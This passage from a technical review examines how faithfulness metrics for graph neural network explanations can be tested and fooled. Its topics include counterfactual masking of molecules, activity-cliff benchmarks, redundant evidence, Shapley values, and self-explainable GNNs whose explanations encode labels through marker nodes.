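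Generating the molecules takes fairly little computing time. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the original CReM program produced 458,401 molecules in 1,088 seconds on one processor, or one every 2.4 milliseconds. The benchmark above has 270,000 combinations of dataset, model, explainer, direction and molecule. With 50 replacements for each combination, generating all 13.5 million molecules would take about nine hours at the same speed.

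The filter can require much more computation, because the explainer has to run on every replacement. GNNExplainer used 100 optimization steps per explanation, so its share of the benchmark would take about 270 million steps. Gradient methods are far faster. The computation is not a serious obstacle for one explanation of one molecule.

### MMACE and MEG

Counterfactual masking also produces counterfactual explanations, which are molecules similar to the original for which the model predicts a different class. Other methods produce these without starting from an attribution. MMACE edits a molecule's SELFIES string, a text notation for chemical structures, by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols. MEG trains a reinforcement learning agent to find small changes to atoms and bonds that alter the prediction, and allows only chemically feasible steps.

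Janisiów and colleagues compared their method with MMACE on the three classification datasets. They replaced the 20% of atoms that Grad-CAM ranked highest and recorded how often the predicted class changed. For the molecules that changed the prediction, they also measured similarity to the original, from 0 to 1, and how hard the molecules would be to synthesize, where a lower score means easier.

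| Method | Changed the class | Similarity | Difficulty of synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMACE | 18–39% | 0.52–0.65 | 3.3–3.7 |
| CReM | 8–30% | 0.44–0.52 | 2.7–3.1 |
| DiffLinker | 15–61% | 0.41–0.46 | 3.6–3.9 |

MMACE produced the molecules closest to the original, but some of them couldn't exist, such as one with a triple bond in a ring. CReM's molecules were the easiest to make of the three methods'. For one hERG blocker, Grad-CAM highlighted a positively charged amine, a common feature of such compounds, and replacing it with neutral groups using CReM changed the prediction.

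The location of the change matters more than these scores for testing an attribution. MMACE can edit any part of the molecule, so a changed prediction doesn't show whether the explainer's atoms were responsible. Counterfactual masking changes only the atoms the explainer chose and any extra ring atoms that CReM has to replace. Even so, replacing Grad-CAM's top atoms with CReM changed the class only 8% of the time on CYP2D6. Without the same figure for random atoms, it's hard to say whether this is a poor result or a sign that these predictions rarely depend on a single part of the molecule.

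### Whether predicted changes are real

A chemist who sees that a replacement lowers the predicted hERG risk will want to know whether it also lowers the actual risk. *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich, 2025) calls a counterfactual truthful if the property really changes as the model predicts.

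For a numerical property, let $y$ be the true value for the original molecule, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\epsilon = |y - \hat{y}|$ the error, with $y'$, $\hat{y}'$ and $\epsilon'$ for the counterfactual. The counterfactual is truthful if the two error intervals don't overlap:

$$[y - \epsilon,\; y + \epsilon] \cap [y' - \epsilon',\; y' + \epsilon'] = \emptyset$$

Suppose the original molecule has a true value of 2.0 and a prediction of 2.2, so its interval runs from 1.8 to 2.2. The model predicts 3.5 for the counterfactual. If the counterfactual's true value is 3.0, its interval runs from 2.5 to 3.5 and it is truthful. If its true value is 2.4, the interval runs from 1.3 to 3.5 and the counterfactual is not truthful. The property rose in the second case, but by much less than the model predicted.

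Checking this requires the true value for molecules that may never have existed, so Teufel and colleagues used a property that a standard program can calculate for any valid molecule. The program estimates how a compound divides between an oily liquid and water. They trained GATv2 networks on about 11,000 molecules. For each test molecule, they generated every valid change to one atom or bond and kept the ten that changed the prediction most. They didn't need MEG's agent because molecules are small enough to try all such changes.

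The share of truthful counterfactuals was 94% to 95% with averages of three networks and 77% with single networks trained to estimate their own uncertainty. Removing the counterfactuals with the most uncertain predictions raised these shares by 4 to 9 percentage points. Stricter filtering raised the share to 100% but left only about 5% of the counterfactuals.

These figures are close to a best case because the networks had learned the formula almost perfectly, explaining at least 98% of the variation in the property. On measured data, the same type of network explained 88% of the variation in solubility and 74% in lipophilicity. Its uncertainty also correlated less with its errors, at 0.35 for solubility and 0.15 for lipophilicity, compared with 0.58 for the calculated property. The initial share of truthful counterfactuals and the benefit of filtering would probably both be lower for real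 measurements. Replacing a whole fragment also changes a molecule more than a single edit does.

Another way to get true values is to define the property by a rule. *Benchmarks for interpretation of QSAR models* does this for several artificial tasks. It uses CReM to replace groups of up to three atoms, making about 300,000 new molecules for each test set, and labels each by the task's rule.

An untruthful counterfactual can still be good evidence about the model, so filtering by truthfulness makes sense for a chemist but could hide the errors a developer is looking for.

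### Activity cliffs

Chemists have already made many such replacements in the laboratory. An activity cliff is a pair of similar molecules with very different potencies. Jiménez-Luna, Skalic and Weskamp turned such pairs into a test for explainers in *Benchmarking molecular feature attribution methods with activity cliffs* (2021). The idea is that if two molecules share a core, the parts they don't share should account for the difference in potency.

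Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna (2023), in *Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks*, used the same data, with measured potencies against 723 proteins. The two molecules in a pair share at least half their structure, and their potencies differ at least tenfold. They removed proteins with too few pairs, which left 350.

The main score, global direction, compares the explainer's average attribution for the unshared atoms in the two molecules. If $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{a}_j$ are these averages and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the measured potencies on a logarithmic scale, the explainer is right when

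$$\text{sign}(\bar{a}_i - \bar{a}_j) = \text{sign}(y_i - y_j)$$

An alternative score labels each unshared atom as positive in the more potent molecule and negative in the other. These labels are less reliable because they depend on the other molecule in the pair. The same chlorine atom could be positive if the other molecule has a weaker group in its place and negative if it has a stronger one. Amara and colleagues therefore rely mainly on global direction, which compares the two molecules directly.

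Every explainer they applied to a GNN did worse than a much simpler combination of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and attributions obtained by changing one atom at a time to an unknown type. They narrowed the gap by training the GNN to attribute differences in potency to the unshared atoms. This improved global direction for 60% to 66% of the proteins, depending on the explainer, but raised the average prediction error from 0.34 to 0.47. The 2021 study had found that no attribution method generalized well enough to unseen molecules.

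A low score here doesn't necessarily mean that the explainer is unfaithful, because the model may be wrong about the pair. If the model predicts that the weaker molecule is the stronger one, a faithful explanation should disagree with the measurement. *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* (van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni, 2022) tested 24 prediction methods on 30 proteins and found that all of them struggled with activity cliffs. *GraphCliff* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary GNNs give the two molecules in a cliff nearly identical internal vectors, despite their different potencies.

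*The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* (2026) shows that which pairs of molecules count as cliffs depends on how researchers represent the molecules and measure their similarity. A benchmark built with one definition may favor models that use a similar representation.

The same pairs can also test faithfulness without a generator. A tester runs the GNN on both molecules and checks whether the attributions agree with the difference between the two predictions, rather than between the two measurements. Both molecules are real, so there are no invalid structures or zeroed atoms. However, changing a group can also alter how the model uses the shared core, and the unshared atoms' scores may miss that part of the effect. The test is also limited to replacements that chemists happened to make.

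Comparing the predictions with the measurements then shows where the error is. If the attributions match the predictions but the predictions contradict the measurements, the explainer has correctly described a mistaken model, and the developer should work on the model. If the predictions match the measurements but the attributions don't, the explainer is the more likely source of the error.

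## Redundant evidence, missing evidence and the size of the explanation

Even when every altered graph is realistic, a removal test can give a misleading score because of how the model combines its evidence. Suppose a GNN looks for a motif, which is a small pattern of nodes and edges such as a nitro group. It could have learned any of three rules:

- **Either copy is enough.** The graph contains two copies of the motif, A and B, and the model predicts the target class if at least one is present.
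- **Both copies are needed.** The graph again contains A and B, but the model predicts the target class only if both are present.
- **The motif must be absent.** The model predicts the target class for any graph without the motif, and this graph has none.

For simplicity, the model always gives the target class a probability of 1 or 0. The background is everything outside the two copies. The best possible scores are 1 for Fid+ and 0 for Fid−.

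| Rule | Explanation | Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either copy is enough | A | 0 | 0 |
| Either copy is enough | A and B | 1 | 0 |
| Either copy is enough | Background | 0 | 1 |
| Both copies are needed | A | 1 | 1 |
| Both copies are needed | A and B | 1 | 0 |
| Both copies are needed | Background | 0 | 1 |
| The motif must be absent | Anything, even an empty explanation | 0 | 0 |

When either copy of the motif is enough for the prediction, copy A gets the same Fid+ as the background, which the model doesn't use. A's perfect Fid− also doesn't show that copy B exists. When both copies are needed, A has a perfect Fid+, but its Fid− is as bad as the background's. When the motif must be absent, every explanation, even a random one, looks perfectly sufficient and completely unnecessary.

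Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer objected to removal tests in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), using the case of two interchangeable motifs. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they argued that removing one motif, A, leaves the output unchanged, so the test makes A look unimportant when it isn't. A Fid+ of zero does correctly show that the prediction would stay the same if only A were missing, but it would be a mistake to conclude that A plays no part in the prediction.

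*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* gives conditions that explain the whole table, based on prime implicants. A prime implicant is a subgraph that preserves the prediction however much of the rest of the graph is removed, and that contains no smaller subgraph that does the same. An explanation is fully sufficient if it contains at least one prime implicant, and its necessity is above zero only if it overlaps with all of them. When either copy is enough, A and B are separate prime implicants, so A contains one but misses the other. When both are needed, the only prime implicant is the pair, which A overlaps with but doesn't contain. When the motif must be absent, the empty graph guarantees the prediction, so it is the only prime implicant. Every explanation contains it, and none can overlap with it.

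### Removing several parts at once

Removing A and B together exposes the redundancy, because the probability then falls from 1 to 0. A tester who suspects that a molecule contains repeated evidence can remove every nitro group at once. Otherwise, the tester can try all pairs of fragments, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A molecule cut into 20 fragments has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

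Comparing the results for a pair with those for its members shows how they work together. If $v$ is the model's output when only the listed copies remain, the interaction is

$$I = v(\{A, B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

It is −1 when either copy is enough, +1 when both are needed and 0 when their effects simply add up.

Message passing can make edges jointly necessary even in a very simple network. If information that raises the output by 1 reaches a node over two edges in a row, deleting either edge lowers the output by 1, and so does deleting both. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) proves that removing any set of edges from only one layer of a linear GNN (one with no nonlinear functions) changes the output by exactly the sum of their separate effects. An ordinary removal test deletes an edge from every layer, and real GNNs are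 nonlinear, so testers can't assume that separate effects will add up.

### Shapley values

A Shapley value averages the effect of adding a part over all the orders in which the parts could arrive. With two copies, there are only two orders:

| Order | What A adds if either copy is enough | What A adds if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

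The Shapley value now gives A credit even though B could replace it. But A gets the same credit under two opposite rules, so the value shows that A matters but not how. The interaction above distinguishes the two rules.

SubgraphX treats the candidate subgraph as one player and every other node as a separate player. If $P$ is the set of players, the value of the candidate $A$ is

$$\phi(A) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{A\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P| - |S| - 1)!}{|P|!}\left[f(S \cup \{A\}) - f(S)\right]$$

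The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the players in $S$ arrive before $A$.

This choice of players affects the result. Suppose each of B's five nodes is a separate player, and the model recognizes B only when all five are present. A arrives before B is complete in five-sixths of the possible orders, so its value is 5/6 (0.83) if either copy is enough. If both are needed, A contributes only when it arrives last, so its value is 1/6 (0.17). A candidate that contained both copies would score 1 under either rule.

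SubgraphX may never consider that candidate, because it searches only connected subgraphs up to a maximum size. If the copies are far apart, a connected subgraph containing both has to include a path between them and may be too large. To save time, Yuan and colleagues also limit the players to nodes within L steps of the candidate, where L is the number of GNN layers (three in their experiments). They set the features of all other nodes to zero in every run. If B is further away and zeroing hides it from the model, A's value becomes 1 when either copy is enough and 0 when both are needed. The limit makes sense for message passing, but a readout combines evidence from the whole graph.

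Exact Shapley values are expensive. With 20 other nodes there are more than a million sets to try, each requiring two runs of the model. Yuan and colleagues timed several methods on 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms:

| Method | Time per molecule | Fid+ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | More than 10 hours | Not available |
| 1,000 sampled sets, drawn from all atoms | 865 seconds | 0.53 |
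| SubgraphX: 100 sampled sets, drawn from nearby atoms | 78 seconds | 0.55 |
| GNNExplainer | 16 seconds | 0.19 |

SubgraphX was 11 times faster than sampling from all atoms, almost entirely because it drew a tenth as many sets. It spends most of its running time scoring many candidates during the search. A tester who only wants the Shapley value of one finished explanation can estimate it from 100 sampled sets, which takes 200 runs of the model.

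### Adding what is missing

To test whether a prediction depends on a motif's absence, the tester has to add the motif and see whether the prediction changes. Adding a different subgraph of the same size in the same place provides a control. Most explainers can't identify what to add, because they score only nodes and edges that already exist. Motifs common in the other class are reasonable first candidates.

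*DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) found a rule of this kind by building GNNs out of decision trees, which people can read directly. On BA-2Motifs, where each graph contains either a house or a cycle, the network predicted "house" if at least five nodes seemed to belong to a house and "cycle" otherwise, so it had learned nothing about cycles. When it classified a graph with a cycle, the attribution highlighted only one of the cycle's nodes. Removing the cycle wouldn't change this prediction, but adding a house would.

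A model trained on real proteins had a similar rule. It counted the nodes that represented certain structures and predicted "enzyme" if the count was low enough. Removing nodes can only lower the count, so doing so can never overturn an "enzyme" prediction.

Another network trained on the same data may behave differently. SubgraphX's average Fid+ on BA-2Motifs was 0.86 in the survey by Yuan and colleagues. If half the graphs contain cycles, the average Fid+ for a network that treats "cycle" as the default could not exceed 0.5, because every cycle graph would score zero. The network in that experiment must therefore have responded to both motifs or to the damage caused by removal. Reporting Fid+ separately for each class makes a default class easy to spot.

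Removal can sometimes identify missing evidence. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* considers a model that checks whether every node has at least one edge. In a graph of three nodes, only two of which are connected, the answer is no. Removing the isolated node changes the answer to yes, while removing either of the others doesn't, so Fid+ correctly identifies the isolated node. But any node kept on its own is isolated, so the answer stays no and all three nodes get a perfect Fid−.

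Unlike missing evidence, evidence against a prediction is present in the graph, but GNNExplainer can give it the same low weight as irrelevant edges. He and colleagues show that GNNExplainer tends to give an edge a weight near 1 if strengthening the edge always raises the target class's score, and near 0 if it always lowers the score. GNNExplainer also penalizes large masks, which pushes the weights of irrelevant edges towards 0. Running it again with the other class as the target separates the two kinds of edge, because only the evidence against the original prediction then gets a high weight.

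### How size affects both scores

*BAGEL* (2022) points out that the full input is also a faithful explanation. Keeping the whole graph preserves the prediction perfectly, so Fid− is zero, but the explanation is useless. Smaller explanations also benefit from each extra edge. Suppose a graph has 20 edges and the model predicts the target class only if four particular edges are all present. Explanations chosen at random would get these average scores on the accuracy versions:

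| Edges in the random explanation | Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

A Fid+ of 0.96 is therefore no better than chance for an explanation with ten edges, but excellent for an explanation with two. For this reason, Yuan and colleagues compare explainers using explanations of similar size, although they can't control the sizes exactly.

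Comparing explanations of equal size is fair, but the result can depend on the size chosen. An explainer that ranks the four edges first has a Fid− of 1 with a budget of three edges and 0 with a budget of four. Plotting Fid+ and Fid− over a range of sizes, with random explanations for comparison, shows where that change happens and therefore how much evidence the model needs.

A metric may also fail to penalize extra edges. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, prove that adding completely irrelevant edges to an explanation doesn't change its Fid+, probability of necessity or robust Fid+. In their example, a one-layer GNN classifies the node at the end of a long line, so only its immediate neighbor can affect the prediction. An explanation containing just the edge between them gets the same Fid+ as one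 containing the whole line. Robust Fid+ doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because it removes the important edge with the same probability however many other edges the explanation contains.

Azzolin and colleagues propose removing a fixed number of edges, $b$, from every explanation. If $r$ of an explanation's $s$ edges matter, the chance of removing at least one of them is

$$1 - \binom{s-r}{b} \Big/ \binom{s}{b}$$

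If two edges are important and $b = 2$ edges are removed at random from the explanation, the chance of removing at least one important edge is 1 for a two-edge explanation and 0.38 for a ten-edge one. The value of $b$ is based on the average graph size in the dataset, because using a percentage of each individual graph would distort the score. Suppose an explanation has two edges, only one of which matters. In a 10-edge graph, removing 10% of the edges removes one edge from the explanation, with a 50% chance that it is the important one. In a 20-edge graph, the same percentage removes both.

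One test used GSAT, a self-explainable GNN, and an artificial dataset called Motif2. When the explanation grew from 30% to 90% of the graph, the robust Fid+ rose from 18 to 21 on a 100-point scale, while the fixed-budget score fell from 54 to 34. The budget was 30% of the average graph, so the fixed-budget test removed nearly all of a typical explanation at the 30% size but only about a third of one at the 90% size.

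A fixed budget can bring back the redundancy problem. If either of two copies of the evidence is enough for the prediction and the budget is too small to break both, an explanation that correctly includes both gets a necessity score of zero. It's worth trying several budgets before concluding that an explanation contains irrelevant edges.

### Why agreement with a planted motif can mislead

Faber and colleagues preferred artificial data with a known answer to removal tests. Researchers plant a motif that determines the label, then check whether an explainer finds it. But the network may not use the motif in the way the researchers intended, and Faber and colleagues identified several pitfalls:

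- **A default class.** The network may recognize only one of two motifs and assign everything else to the other class, as in the house-and-cycle example. No explainer should then highlight the second motif.
- **More evidence than necessary.** The network may need only part of the motif, so a correct explanation will look incomplete.
- **A trivial solution.** Selecting the nearest neighbors, or the nodes that the PageRank algorithm ranks highest, may find the motif without examining the network at all.
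- **A weak network.** If the network performs poorly, the explainer may be describing its mistakes correctly.
- **An unsuitable architecture.** The design of the network may force it to use information from outside the motif.

Müller and colleagues found redundant evidence in Tree-Cycles, which attaches cycles to a balanced binary tree. Apart from the root, only the nodes in the cycles have exactly two neighbors. The network identified a cycle node by whether its neighbors had two neighbors each. It did this in its second layer, before information could have traveled around the whole cycle. The correct explanation was therefore the nodes two steps away, and an explainer that returned the full cycle would have been wrong about the network. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports a similar problem with house motifs. For several types of node, the smaller square or triangle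 led to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole house.

Faber and colleagues designed three benchmarks to avoid these pitfalls, based on infection spread, communities and negative evidence. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, no explainer succeeded on all three. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduces a generator of artificial graphs for the same purpose and finds that explainers fail when the correct explanation is large.

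The explanation treated as correct for a real dataset can also be wrong. Müller and colleagues report that every molecule in MUTAG has a nitro group, so its presence can't separate the classes, although many studies treat it as the correct explanation. They found a simple rule based on counting neighbors that was 89% accurate. Some of the confusion arises because several papers use the larger Mutagenicity dataset but call it MUTAG, so comparing results on "MUTAG" requires checking which dataset each study used.

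Before scoring explainers against a planted motif, a tester can remove the motif's edges in different combinations to see how much of it the network needs, which can help to validate the motif as ground truth. Similarly, *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* recommends searching for the smallest motif that leads a particular GNN to the right prediction and using that as the ground truth.

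### The score depends on which changes are allowed

Azzolin and colleagues define strict versions of both properties. An explanation is strictly sufficient if no change to the complement affects the model's output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation does. It is strictly faithful if it is both. In practice, a tester samples some of the possible changes and averages their effects. If $\Delta(G, G')$ is the difference between the outputs for the original graph and an altered one, the two averages are

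$$\text{Suf} = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}[\Delta(G, G')], \qquad \text{Nec} = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}[\Delta(G, G')]$$

Sampling from $p_R$ keeps the explanation and changes the complement, while sampling from $p_C$ does the reverse. Fid+, Fid−, their robust versions and the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency all fit this template. They differ in how they measure the change in output and in which altered graphs they allow.

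Azzolin and colleagues convert the averages to $\exp(-\text{Suf})$ and $1 - \exp(-\text{Nec})$ so that higher scores are better. If $\Delta$ only measures whether the predicted class changed, sufficiency ranges from 0.37 to 1 and necessity from 0 to 0.63, so a necessity of 0.6 is close to perfect.

One way to change the complement is complement swapping, which keeps one graph's explanation and attaches it to the complement of another graph from the dataset. This can reveal some missing evidence. If the target class depends on a motif's absence, the swap may bring the motif in and change the prediction. But this can happen only if the explainer left the motif out of the other graph's explanation, so the result depends on how well the explainer did on both graphs.

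Azzolin and colleagues prove that an explanation can get a perfect score with one set of changed graphs and the worst possible score with another. In the proof, the second set consists entirely of graphs that contain the explanation but get a very different prediction. This shows what a careless or dishonest tester could do, but it doesn't show that the usual metrics disagree this much.

Their experimental evidence is weaker. They measured the sufficiency of explanations from GSAT and two other networks, LECI and CIGA, on Motif2. When the test included complement swapping, LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78. When it only removed edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. This change in order could be due to chance, since the standard deviations were 1 to 3 points over five training runs. CIGA came last in both tests, but its score rose from 65 to 73 with the same explanations, which is harder to attribute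 to chance.

### When only the whole graph is faithful

Strict faithfulness is a useless goal for injective GNNs, which preserve every difference between their inputs. This property also lets a network such as GIN distinguish as many graphs as possible. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the only strictly faithful explanation of an injective GNN's prediction is everything that can reach the output. That means the entire graph for a graph-level prediction, and every node and edge within $L$ steps of the node for a node-level prediction with $L$ layers.

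If an explanation leaves out a part of the graph that can reach the output, changing that part changes the output probabilities at least slightly, because the GNN is injective. The explanation therefore isn't strictly sufficient. If it includes a part that can't reach the output, changing that part has no effect, so the explanation isn't strictly necessary. The only explanation that is both strictly sufficient and strictly necessary is the exact set of parts that can reach the output. The graph and the number of layers alone determine that set, so the explanation reveals nothing about what the model learned.

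The proof covers changes that remove or alter parts of the graph, but not additions. It also depends on measuring probabilities rather than predicted classes, because a small change in probability may leave the predicted class the same. Trained networks may not be injective, since the common ReLU function turns every negative number into zero, which can erase differences. The result also excludes self-explainable GNNs that select a subgraph and base the prediction on it alone, although in practice information from the rest of the graph often leaks in.

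A tester can avoid the problem by setting a tolerance. If changing a distant carbon moves the probability of "mutagenic" from 0.920 to 0.919, a strictly faithful explanation must include that carbon. With a tolerance of 0.01, the explanation can omit it, and the size of the smallest explanation that passes becomes informative. That explanation may still be large. On two real datasets, Azzolin and colleagues found that networks designed to select a subgraph often gave nearly identical scores to all parts of the graph. Requiring a short explanation would misrepresent a model whose evidence is spread throughout the graph.

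## Trying the test on explanations known to be wrong

A good score on a faithfulness test can mean that the explanation is right or that the test is too lenient. To find out which, a tester can run the test on explanations known to be false. A sound test should reject most of them.

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics on explanations known to be false, obtained from self-explainable GNNs. Researchers had mostly checked new metrics in other ways, such as comparing their scores with annotated explanations. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) had already found limitations in both self-explainable GNNs and the metrics for judging them.

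### How an explanation can carry a code

Many self-explainable GNNs work in two stages. An extractor $e$ reads the whole graph $G$, gives each node a relevance score and passes on the top-scoring part, $R = e(G)$, as the explanation. A classifier $g$ then makes the prediction from $R$:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

This design doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, even though the classifier receives only the selected nodes. The extractor processes the whole graph, so it can compute the label itself and pass it to the classifier through its choice of nodes. The explanation then shows the nodes that encode the label rather than the evidence that determined it.

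Azzolin and colleagues prove that a code of this kind can be an optimal solution for five published designs: GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The graph fully determines the true label.
- Every graph contains the same marker nodes, one for each class. Since they occur in every graph, their presence provides no information about the label.
- The extractor gives each node either the highest score or a fixed low one, with nothing in between.
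- The explanation contains at least one node.

Under these assumptions, each design has a version that selects the marker for the correct class and predicts the class from that marker. This version has the lowest possible average loss over the data distribution.

SMGNN's training objective favors the code. One part of the loss penalizes wrong predictions, and the code never produces one. Another part, meant to make explanations useful by keeping them short, penalizes the share of nodes in the explanation. The code uses only one node, the fewest allowed, while an explanation that showed 12 nodes of a 14-node graph would incur 12 times the size penalty.

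The theorem shows that such solutions exist, but not that training will find them. A second version relaxes the requirement for marker nodes and needs only that every graph contain at least one subgraph from a list reserved for its class. If these subgraphs are no larger than the correct explanation, using them as a code gives a loss at least as low as showing the correct explanation.

The marker for each class is arbitrary, so two equally accurate networks can assign the markers in opposite ways. A developer who controls the training can also deliberately hide a network's evidence this way.

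### Seven red nodes and five blue ones

Azzolin and colleagues use graphs of red and blue nodes to illustrate the problem. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has more blue nodes than red ones, and to class 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, neither connected to anything. The extractor selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and the green node otherwise. The classifier predicts class 1 if it receives the violet node and class 0 if it receives the green one. If it receives neither, it gives each class a probability of 0.5.

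Take a graph with seven red nodes and five blue ones. The network correctly predicts class 0, and its explanation is the green node.

| Input to the network | Red and blue nodes | Node selected | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 7 red, 5 blue | Green | Class 0 |
| Green node only | None | Green | Class 0 |
| Green, violet and one blue node | 1 blue | Violet | Class 1 |
| Everything except the green node | 7 red, 5 blue | None | Undecided |

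Keeping only the green node preserves the prediction, so Fid− is zero and the explanation looks perfectly sufficient. The prediction stays the same because a graph with no red or blue nodes counts as a tie, and ties belong to class 0. Adding back the violet node and one blue node changes the prediction to class 1 even though the green node is still there, so the green node doesn't guarantee class 0.

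### Why necessity tests approve the code

Removing the green node leaves the classifier without a code, so its output changes from a confident class 0 to undecided. Under a necessity test, the green node therefore counts as important. The same would happen with any code, because the second stage does respond to it. Requiring an explanation to be sufficient as well as necessary doesn't help, because the green node passes both the Fid+ and Fid− tests.

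Azzolin and colleagues describe such explanations as unrelated to how the network infers the label. That is slightly too strong, because the green node is part of the computation. A complete explanation of this prediction would be the green node plus any five of the seven red nodes. With five red nodes, the blue ones can't outnumber them, and the green node has to be present to carry the answer. The green node belongs to all 21 such sets. The explanation is misleading because it leaves out the red nodes, and necessity tests don't detect omissions.

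Checking whether the explanation is stable wouldn't expose the code either, because the network keeps selecting the green node as long as changes to the red and blue nodes leave the class the same.

### What each metric is allowed to change

Azzolin and colleagues classify faithfulness metrics by how each metric changes the graph. If this report has a name for a metric, the table uses it.

| Property tested | Change to the graph | Metrics |
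|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the whole explanation | Fid+, probability of necessity |
| Necessity | Remove some of the explanation's edges | Robust Fid+, fixed-budget necessity (Nec) |
| Sufficiency | Remove the whole complement | Fid−, probability of sufficiency, GEF |
| Sufficiency | Remove some of the complement's edges | Robust Fid−, SimOAR |
| Sufficiency | Swap the complement for another graph's | Suf |
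| Sufficiency | Remove any nodes and edges from the complement | Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) |

Each kind of change misses some of the ways the prediction can depend on the graph. In the example, the prediction depends on the number of red and blue nodes, so removing edges doesn't affect it. Removing the whole complement tests only one altered graph, which happens to belong to class 0.

Complement swapping fails because, in this study, the new complement always came from a graph of the same class. If the original graph has at least as many red nodes as blue ones, so does its replacement, and the prediction stays the same. Taking complements from the other class as well would remove this particular problem.

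Counterfactual Fidelity (CF) doesn't fit the table because it leaves the graph unchanged. It adds random noise to the relevance scores and runs only the classifier. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change a lot.

### The rejection ratio

The metrics use different scales, so Azzolin and colleagues compared them by the share of explanations that each one rejects. For a set $D$ of graphs and their explanations, and a set $\mathcal{I}$ of allowed changes, the rejection ratio of a sufficiency metric is

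$$\text{RejRatio}_{\mathcal{I}}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(G,R) \in D}\; \max_{G' \in \mathcal{I}} \mathbb{1}\left\{f(G) \neq f(G')\right\}$$

The maximum is 1 if at least one altered graph $G'$ gets a different prediction, so one counterexample is enough to reject an explanation. For a necessity metric, an explanation fails if at least one change to it leaves the prediction the same. Azzolin and colleagues tried up to 50 altered graphs per explanation. They also counted a prediction as changed if it became very uncertain, for example if a class's probability was between 0.4 and 0.6 with two classes.

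They tested three designs: GSAT, SMGNN and DIR, which always keeps a fixed share of the nodes. The false explanations were the green and violet nodes in the colored graphs, background pixels in images of digits, hydrogen or carbon atoms in molecules, and a comma or period in sentences. The molecules come from the larger Mutagenicity dataset, which the paper calls MUTAG. The table shows the range across the three designs. Higher is better because all these explanations are false.

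| Metric | Colored nodes | Digits | MUTAG | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Robust Fid− | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Suf | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| Fid+ | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| CF | 5–50% | 91–95% | 55–69% | 23–42% |
| EST | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

Every metric except EST did badly on at least one dataset. Fid+ rejected only about 5% of the false explanations on MUTAG, probably because the explanation for one class was the carbon atoms. Removing the carbon from an organic molecule leaves so little that almost any prediction would change, which makes the carbon look necessary.

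Two details of the comparison favor some metrics over others. Fid− and Fid+ make a single change to each graph, while EST has 50 chances to find a counterexample. The second detail is that, according to the paper's appendix, the robust Fid− removed each edge of the complement with a probability of 0.9, whereas Zheng and colleagues kept 90% of these edges in the original Robust Fidelity work. If the code matches the description, this version was much harsher than the original, and its high rejection ratios on digits and molecules may not apply to the usual version. The difference shouldn't matter for the colored nodes, where the class doesn't depend on edges.

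### The Extension Sufficiency Test

EST looks for any graph between the explanation and the full graph that changes the model's output:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two outputs, and a score of zero is best. The whole network, including the extractor, runs on each altered graph. Running the classifier on the green node alone would always give class 0.

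Trying every possible $G'$ would take too long, so Azzolin and colleagues sample 50 of them:

1. Keep every node in the explanation, and keep each other node with a probability of one half.
2. Among the remaining edges, keep those in the explanation, and keep each other edge with a probability of one half.
3. Run the network on the result and record how much its output differs from the original.
4. Repeat this 50 times and report the largest difference.

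With seven red nodes and five blue ones, about 19% of samples contain more blue nodes than red ones. Half of those also contain the violet node, so about 10% of all samples change the prediction to class 1. The chance that at least one of 50 samples does so is over 99%. EST uses the maximum change over the samples because the average would be only about 0.1, which would make the green node look nearly sufficient.

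The search works less well on lopsided graphs. With 60 red nodes and 20 blue ones, fewer than two samples in a million contain more blue nodes than red ones, so EST would almost certainly accept the green node. Such graphs probably explain why EST rejected only about half of the false explanations on the colored-node data. For GSAT, larger budgets raised EST's rejection ratio to about 65%, while the other metrics either didn't improve or leveled off at about 17%. A targeted search could do better, since removing all the red nodes at once would change the prediction.

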